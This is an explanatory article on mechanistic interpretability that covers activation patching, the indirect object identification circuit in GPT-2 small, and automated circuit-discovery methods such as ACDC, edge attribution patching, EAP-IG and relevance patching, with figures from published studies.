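# Automated discovery of circuits and causal subspaces in language models

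## Circuits, subspaces and causal tests

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training sets the billions of weights behind each prediction, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that procedure after training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of what a network computes internally, with the aim of restating it as an algorithm a person can follow.

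Researchers first searched for circuits and subspaces by hand, for one behaviour in one small model at a time. Since about 2023 they have left more and more of the searching to algorithms. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, and of the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. A subspace is a set of directions in the model's internal activations that carries some piece of information, such as which of two names appeared twice.

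### The residual stream and the computation graph

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. This running vector, one for each token position, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

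Two kinds of component add vectors to the stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. At each position, the head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, mixes their vectors according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. It computes the weights by comparing a query vector from the receiving position with a key vector from each position it can draw from. A third vector, the value, determines what the head copies. One head can therefore influence a later one by changing where the later head attends, through the queries or keys, or what it copies, through the values.

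A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream. Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron.

Leaving aside some rescaling along the way, the vector at the end is just a sum:

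final vector = initial vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

A transformer can therefore be drawn as a graph. The output of a head in layer 2 is one term of the vector that a head in layer 9 receives, so the first head can affect the second directly, not only through components in layers 3 to 8. Li and Subramani (2026) describe the usual construction in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The nodes are components, normally attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two components whenever the output of one can reach the input of the other. A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph.

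GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. That makes 156 components, with a little over 11,000 edges between them. Qwen3 4B, a more recent but still small model from Alibaba, has 1,188 components and nearly 700,000 edges by the same count.

### Superposition

Neurons are finer units than heads and MLP blocks, but most don't stand for one recognisable thing, which makes it harder to find information inside a model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

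The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, and they take each feature to correspond to a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions need only be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. The features then interfere with each other, since one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Interference is low when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time.

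In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often each feature was absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) spells out this pigeonhole argument. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise from their toy results to real networks.

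The residual stream gives a second reason to look at directions, independent of superposition. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect any single dimension of the stream to mean anything. MLP neurons are different because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. In either place, a search that considers only single coordinates will probably miss some features. Researchers therefore study subspaces and learned features, which are directions found by training an auxiliary network on the activations.

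### Where a behaviour happens and where information sits

Circuit discovery means finding where a model computes a behaviour, and subspace discovery means finding where in an activation vector it holds a particular piece of information. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a separate track for each. The first scores methods that locate components and connections, and the second scores methods that locate the part of a vector that plays the role of a named variable.

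Researchers can find the circuit for a task without finding the subspaces it uses, and vice versa. For a model adding 47 and 38, a circuit could correctly list the heads and MLP blocks that matter without showing which directions hold the carried 1. Someone could also find the subspace for the carry in a middle layer while knowing little about which components put it there.

A quick way to look for a subspace is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation. An accurate probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and there is now a fair amount of evidence that information can be present without being used.

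*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration using BERT, a Google model from 2018. From the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, a linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues then removed every direction from which a linear classifier could recover this property, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. When they did the same for fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could decode with 90% accuracy, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 12%. Removing 585 random directions also cut accuracy, to 56%, so the number of directions removed explains only part of the fall. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but the experiment shows that its word-prediction layer makes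 little use of them.

The gap persists in newer work. In one of the settings in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials on which the model had just given a wrong one. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They decomposed the model's activations into learned features and ranked these twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. They then ablated features, which means removing their contribution from the activation. Ablating features near the top of both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating a matched set that ranked high only for the probe flipped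 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker (12% against 8.5%) when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, so I would trust the ordering more than the ratio.

The reverse mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, swapping the activations at certain middle-layer positions changed the predicted count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those positions. To find out what a model uses, one has to change something inside it and measure the effect on the output.

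### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching does this by replacing an internal activation with the value it takes on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which is easiest to follow on one sentence:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to*

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A convenient output measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It is positive when the model gives the correct name the higher logit. The values below are invented for illustration.

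1. Write a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in one chosen respect. Changing the second "John" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", and the right answer is now "John".
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations. Say the logit difference is +3.0 on the original and −3.0 on the counterfactual.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say a head in layer 9 at the last position, with its value from the counterfactual run. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
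4. Measure the logit difference again. Say it has dropped to +1.2.
5. Undo the change and repeat with the next component.

The head's indirect effect is the change the patch caused, here 1.8, or 30% of the 6-point gap between the two prompts. The term comes from causal mediation analysis. Changing the prompt changes the output through many paths, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through the chosen component.

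One can also patch in the opposite direction, restoring the head's original value during the counterfactual run. With m for the logit difference, x for the original prompt, x′ for the counterfactual and h for the component, the two effects are:

| Patch | Indirect effect | Illustrative values | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value into the original run | m(x) − m(x, with h from x′) | 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 | Necessity: does the behaviour suffer without the right value? |
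| Original value into the counterfactual run | m(x′, with h from x) − m(x′) | −2.4 − (−3.0) = 0.6 | Sufficiency: does the right value bring the behaviour back? |

Many papers call the first direction noising and the second denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small cases to show that the two directions can find different components. Suppose a later component needs the right input from both head A and head B. Spoiling either head breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. Restoring one head alone has no effect, because the other still has the wrong value, so the sufficiency test misses both. Now suppose that either head is enough by itself. Restoring one brings the behaviour back, so the sufficiency test finds both. Spoiling one has no effect, because the other still provides the right input, so the necessity test misses both.

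Positive sufficiency results also need careful interpretation, because they show only that a component is sufficient given everything upstream of it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer, but the neuron only had that output because the head had already copied "Nobel" in the original run.

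Both tests also miss components that respond only to what the two prompts have in common. In the Mary and John example, a component that only indicates that some name should come next has nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing, however much the model relies on it.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task and used patching to trace a circuit for it by hand in GPT-2 small. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure could solve the task by finding the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

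Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a narrower form of activation patching in which the replaced value reaches only a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's queries. For counterfactuals, they used the same sentences with three unrelated names.

In the first round, Wang and colleagues found a few late heads with a strong direct effect on the logits. The heads that helped the model predict the correct name attended from the last position to "Mary" and copied that name, so they called them name mover heads. To check the copying, they passed the vectors of many names through each name mover head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

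To find out what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", they next patched the paths into the name movers' queries. This identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject). These heads attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first. They pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect.

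Tracing the circuit back one more step led to heads that are active at the second "John" and detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly, using information that a previous token head has stored at the word after the first "John", recording that this word follows that name.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The two groups not described above are negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit, and backup name movers, which take over when the regular name movers are disabled. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with average values, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence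 such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

Wang and colleagues also report gaps in their account. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and found some, which means the circuit is incomplete. Their explanation omits the MLP blocks, although the model cannot do the task when all of the blocks after the first layer are ablated. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

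This work covered one sentence pattern in a model of 117 million parameters. At every stage a person had to choose the next target, patch every head, inspect the attention patterns, guess a function and devise an experiment to test the guess. Li and Subramani point out that patching takes a separate run of the model for each component. Their models have between 229,376 and 350,208 components when each neuron is counted as one. Automation began with scoring the components and deciding which to keep, because that work is repetitive and has a clear measure of success, while guessing what a head does is hard to automate. IOI remained a standard test bed because its answers are single tokens, which are easy to score, and because researchers can compare what a new method finds with the heads that Wang and colleagues had already described. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still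 used the task on GPT-2 small for these reasons.

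## Choosing the prompts, the output measure and the units

Before starting a search, a researcher has to choose a set of prompts with a counterfactual for each, an output metric, a value to replace each ablated activation, and the size of the units to score. Changing any of these can change the circuit the search finds, even when the model and the behaviour stay the same.

### The counterfactual prompt

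Patching misses components that act the same on both prompts, so the choice of counterfactual largely determines which task the search is about, as Mueller and colleagues point out. For the Mary and John prompt, one option is to replace the second "John" with a new name, such as "Bob". Then no name occurs twice, and nothing in the sentence favours "Mary" over "John" as the answer. The other option is to exchange "Mary" and "John" throughout, which changes the right answer to "John" but still leaves one name occurring twice.

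Patching with the new name identifies the computation that detects a repetition and rules a name out. When the names are exchanged instead, both runs contain a repetition, so patching a head that only detects that a name has appeared before has little effect.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how much the choice of counterfactuals matters in GPT-2 small. They ranked all 144 heads by indirect effect and looked at the top 26, the size of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. All four of that circuit's induction heads made the top 26, one of them in second place, when the counterfactuals had three different names, but none did when the counterfactuals swapped the names. A researcher who started with swapped names could have run the search correctly and still reported an IOI circuit with no induction heads.

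The model also has to be able to do the task. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small got 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, so there is little point in looking for its multiple-choice circuit. Writing the pairs is also laborious, and Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Of the 13 search methods in their software library, 11 need paired prompts.

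### The output measure

Three measures are common. For the Mary and John prompt, with p for the probability of a token, they are:

- logit difference, as before, which also equals ln[p(Mary) / p(John)]
- probability difference = p(Mary) − p(John)
- KL divergence = the sum, over every token t in the vocabulary, of p_full(t) × ln[p_full(t) / p_ablated(t)]

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the ablated model gives the same probabilities as the full model, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. The invented values below show how much the three measures can disagree. In these examples, the probabilities of all other tokens stay in the same proportion to each other.

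| | p(Mary) | p(John) | Logit difference | Probability difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Ablation makes both names ten times less likely | 0.06 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| Ablation makes only "John" ten times less likely | 0.60 | 0.003 | 5.3 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The first ablation leaves little probability on either name, but the logit difference doesn't change because it depends only on the ratio of the two names' probabilities. That suits a search for how the model selects one name over the other, but the search will miss whatever makes the model predict a name at all. The logit difference is also very sensitive to changes in the probability of an answer that was already unlikely, as the last row shows.

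The probability difference rises as the model puts more probability on the right answer, for whatever reason, and flattens out once the model is nearly certain. It extends easily to tasks with many right answers, since one can add their probabilities. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's on every token, including the full model's mistakes, so a search that uses it should also keep components that hurt the task.

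Following Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, which was based on earlier experiments, Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference. But they add that no choice is perfect and that the measure defines the task just as the counterfactual does. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, also count how often the circuit and the full model predict the same token, which they consider closer to actual behaviour.

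### The replacement value

Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carried, including information that is the same on every prompt. Zero is also arbitrary, and later layers may receive a vector unlike any they normally get. Replacing the activation with its mean over a set of related prompts removes only what varies across the set. Replacing it with its value on a counterfactual prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts, and the model actually produces that value.

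The fourth choice is an "optimal" constant, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024. Gradient descent finds the fixed replacement value that harms the model's predictions least, so any remaining harm comes from losing the information rather than from an unusual value.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a case where the correct circuit depends on how edges are ablated. They used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In the compiled model, one attention head uses only the token positions from its input edge. Positions are the same on every prompt, so patching the edge with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge falls outside the circuit.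 Setting the edge to zero removes the position information, so the edge belongs in the circuit.

Earlier researchers had graded three search algorithms against the circuit that zero ablation requires, even though all three used values from other prompts, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit for the matching kind of ablation, and had all of them score edges, all three recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues draw the same lesson for IOI, recommending zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision should be assumed.

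Mueller and colleagues compared replacement values directly. They ran edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once, with three kinds of value. For each kind they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computed the faithfulness of each, with m for the logit difference:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]

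A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The final score is the area between 1 and the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a lower score is better. Randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7 on IOI.

| Model, on IOI | Counterfactual values | Means | Optimal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.25 | not run |
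| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.04 | not run |

An earlier version of the benchmark paper gave 0.28 and 0.29 for the last two figures in the GPT-2 row. The gap in that row is large, but the test used counterfactual values for everything outside the circuit, which gave an advantage to a search that used the same values. Mueller and colleagues say they expected the result. On Qwen, the three kinds of value gave almost the same results. The comparison is good evidence for matching the search to the test, but much weaker evidence that counterfactual values are better in themselves.

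### Components, edges, neurons and positions

Patching a component's output changes the input to every later component, while patching an edge changes the input to only one. A search over edges can therefore keep a head's connection to one later head and drop its other connections. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a distance of 0.38 on IOI when it scored whole components and 0.03 when it scored edges. Part of that gap arises because Mueller and colleagues count a component as all its outgoing edges when they measure circuit size.

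Units can also be smaller than a whole component. Mueller and colleagues allow circuits made of "neurons", meaning any single dimension of a component's output, and count each neuron as a fraction of that component's edges. Whole paths from input to output can also serve as units, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how much these choices can change a published result. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the IOI circuit by ablating whole components, using mean values and specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit by ablating edges instead, the figure rose substantially, and with token positions kept separate the median was well over 100%. Using values from other prompts instead of means lowered the figure, as did ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies.

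Even the order of averaging affected the score. If the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first (75% and 200%) and then averaging gives 138%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by averaging the percentages. They also found that the percentages varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single examples. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same method. Benchmarks such as Mueller and colleagues' have since fixed these settings to make scores comparable, though other settings could still be chosen.

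Wang and colleagues tracked by hand where in the sentence each head was active, whereas most automated methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with this. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total near zero, and an edge with a small effect at every position can outrank one that is crucial at a single position. To measure the cancellation, they ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI with and without letting positive and negative scores offset each other across positions. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17%, whereas lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts differed by about 4%. The figures for the second problem were almost identical.

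Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, gives each edge a separate score at each position. It also scores the links between positions, which run through an attention head's queries, keys and values. On a task about years, it found circuits that were as faithful as the older method's but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

This is simple only when every prompt has the same length and structure. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply the labels. At first it put all four digits of a starting year in one span. When they also gave it the tokens that most affected the output of the model under study, it split the year into two pairs of digits, as human-designed labels did, and the resulting circuits were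 about as faithful as those based on the human labels. The spans must still come in the same order in every prompt, which rules out freely varying text.

### The dataset

A search usually averages its scores over a set of prompts written to represent the task, which assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They mixed two tasks in equal parts, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone scored 0.60 on the boxes but 0.12 on addition.

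The mixed circuit scored as well as the two separate ones, so its score didn't reveal that it combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 70% in only one, and 2% in neither. These circuits contained 5% of the model's roughly one million edges, or about 50,000, which is easily enough to include two mechanisms.

A circuit found on one variant of a task may not work on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on related variants, for 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.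 Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret, since one mechanism might contain the other or the two might overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues propose scoring the edges for each prompt separately, grouping prompts whose important edges are similar, and then searching for a circuit in each group. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from a single task. The grouping also worked well on the seven clearest pairs of variants of the same task, although they had told the algorithm how many groups to form. On the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. For now, the grouping can suggest where a task might divide, but testing a circuit on reworded prompts is a simpler check.

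### A worked set-up

Haklay and colleagues' experiment on years, a task known as Greater-Than, shows how the choices fit together in GPT-2 small.

1. **Prompts.** Each one has the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with two digits above 41. Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts for the search and 500 for the test, and kept only those that the model completes validly.
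2. **Counterfactual.** The starting year becomes 1701. Almost any ending is now valid, so the model has no reason to prefer endings above 41. The century and the need for a year stay the same, and the search will therefore skip the components that handle only those.
3. **Output measure.** There are 58 valid endings, which makes a logit difference between two tokens awkward. Haklay and colleagues used the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.
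4. **Replacement value.** An ablated edge takes its value from the 1701 prompt, in the search and in the test.
5. **Units.** The search scores edges, separately at each position. All prompts have the same number of tokens in the same roles, so no labelled spans are necessary.
6. **Test.** With every edge outside the circuit ablated, Haklay and colleagues divided the circuit's probability difference by the full model's, and counted how often the two predicted the same token. Given what Rai and colleagues found, it would be sensible to add a second test set with different wording.

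## Scoring components and connections one at a time

Once a researcher has chosen the prompts, the output measure and the units, a program can do the repeated patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand for IOI. Most search methods estimate the indirect effect of each component or edge, then build a circuit from the parts with the largest effects. They differ mainly in how they estimate these effects and how much computation that takes.

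### ACDC: patch every edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which runs the patching experiments directly:

1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Work through the components from the output back to the input. At each component, take the incoming edges in turn, starting with those from the latest layers.
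3. Give the edge its value from the counterfactual prompt, leave all earlier replacements in place, and run the model.
4. If the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. When no edges are left to test, return the ones that remain.

Each test compares the output with that of the current subgraph, not the full model, so many small losses can add up. On the Docstring task, which involves completing the documentation of Python functions, a run with a threshold of 0.095 ended with a circuit whose KL divergence from the full model was 1.2. The result can also depend on which edges the algorithm tests first, as Conmy and colleagues saw on one of their tasks.

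Their best-known result is on Greater-Than, the task about years. In GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. (The total is almost three times the 11,000 given earlier because it counts the inputs to a head's queries, keys and values separately.) All 68 belonged to a circuit already traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. In 2023 this was good evidence that a program could do the patching stage of circuit research. But the hand-traced circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them.

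The circuit that ACDC finds depends heavily on the threshold. On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It contained none of the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. At about 0.004, ACDC kept 443 edges and found negative name movers, but also many heads that are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Someone studying a new behaviour would have no hand-traced circuit to help choose between the two thresholds.

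ACDC's results also depend on the output measure. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and scored how well it separated the edges of the known circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing. With KL divergence, it scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on Greater-Than. It scored only 0.59 on IOI with logit difference and 0.46 on Greater-Than with probability difference. The 68-edge circuit was a good result, but it came from a run on probability difference, which did poorly overall.

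ACDC is also slow because it needs a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. The nine-head IOI run took only eight minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU because Conmy and colleagues had not split the heads into queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and each pass also takes more compute in a larger model.

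### Attribution patching: estimate every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the separate runs with an estimate based on gradients. Let a be an activation on the original prompt, a′ its value on the counterfactual prompt, and m(a) the output measure as a function of that activation, with everything else in the model computed as usual. Close to a, the function is approximately a straight line whose slope is the gradient:

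m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Rearranging gives an estimate of the indirect effect:

m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

When a is a vector, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A forward pass on each prompt gives every a and a′. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation. Each pair of prompts therefore requires two forward passes and one backward pass, no matter how many components the model has.

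Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching the edge from component u to component v changes just one term of the sum that v receives, from z_u to z′_u, so the score is:

score(u→v) = (z_u − z′_u) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

All edges into v share the same gradient. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges end at only 445 places (432 query, key and value inputs, 12 MLP inputs and the final output), and one backward pass computes the gradients at all of them.

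Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with known circuits. On two of them, ranking edges by the size of their EAP scores recovered the known circuit better than ACDC did. But the scores were poor estimates of the true effects of patching. On the Docstring task, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in those effects and were about twice as large on average.

To find out why, Syed and colleagues gradually moved some of the edges with the largest errors, one at a time, from their original values to their counterfactual values. The logit difference changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. A rough estimate can still separate the most important edges from the thousands that hardly matter. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination beat EAP alone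 on the Docstring task.

### Zero gradients and EAP-IG

Underestimates can do more damage than overestimates, because the search drops an important edge if its score is close to zero. Suppose the output measure is min(a, 1), where a is an activation that equals 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the function is flat above a = 1, so its gradient at a = 3 is 0 and attribution patching gives (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.

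Integrated gradients, published by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With five steps, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. More steps bring the estimate closer to the true change of 1, because the average gradient over the whole interval, times the distance, equals the total change.

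| Where the gradient comes from | Average gradient | Estimated effect (true effect: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original value only (a = 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual value only (a = 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Both ends | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 steps | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 steps | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 steps | 0.33 | 0.99 |

KL divergence is an extreme case of the same problem. The full model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient there is zero with respect to every activation, and EAP would score every edge zero.

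Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined the two techniques as EAP-IG. They run the model on blends of the two prompts. Words cannot be blended, but the vectors that represent them at the model's input can. With e and e′ for the input vectors of the original and counterfactual prompts and K for the number of steps, the blends are:

e′ + (k/K) × (e − e′), for k = 1, 2, …, K

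EAP-IG averages the gradient at v's input over these runs and multiplies the average by the same difference, z_u − z′_u. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP.

They compared the two on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gap was large on subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which every faithful circuit needed. On IOI, with logit difference as the measure, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

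EAP-IG's scores correlated better with real patching effects than EAP's did, but their average error was not consistently smaller. Blending the prompts changes every activation in the model at once, whereas patching changes one edge and leaves the other inputs alone. Averaging over more steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will approach the patching effect.

At about the same time, Marks and colleagues developed a variant that is closer to the worked example because it keeps the original prompt and blends the activation itself. For a single activation, this does converge on the true patching effect. But blending an activation in an early layer changes all the later ones, so each stage of the model needs its own set of passes. In a model with 12 layers, each with an attention stage and an MLP stage, five steps would take 120 passes instead of 5. Hanna and colleagues found that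 the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from the 5-pass version.

They also tried averaging the gradients on the two unblended prompts. This average overshoots in the worked example, but EAP-IG clearly beat it only on subject–verb agreement. On the three tasks where they varied the number of steps, three steps worked about as well as fifty. Most of the benefit seems to come from not giving an important edge a score of zero, and accuracy beyond that seems to matter much less.

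### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, like EAP, but replaces the gradient with a slope from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining the outputs of neural networks (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). This older method starts with the value of the output measure and divides it among the activations of the layer below, then repeats the process layer by layer. Its rules aim to keep the total the same at every layer.

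In the worked example, min(a, 1) equals a multiplied by some factor, and at a = 3 that factor is 1/3. If one treats the factor as a constant, the slope is 1/3 and not 0, and the score is (3 − 0) × 1/3 = 1, the correct answer. The main rules for transformers work in a similar way:

- **Normalisation.** These layers rescale the residual stream. The rule treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- **Attention.** The rule treats the attention weights as constants, which makes a head's output a fixed weighted sum.
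- **The non-linear function in an MLP block.** The usual functions multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. The rule treats that factor as a constant.
- **Gates.** Many newer models multiply two activations together. If they are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but activation times gradient gives 6 for each one and 12 in total. The rule halves both, so the total is 6 again.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models, using counterfactuals that swapped the two names. RelP's largest improvements over attribution patching were for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

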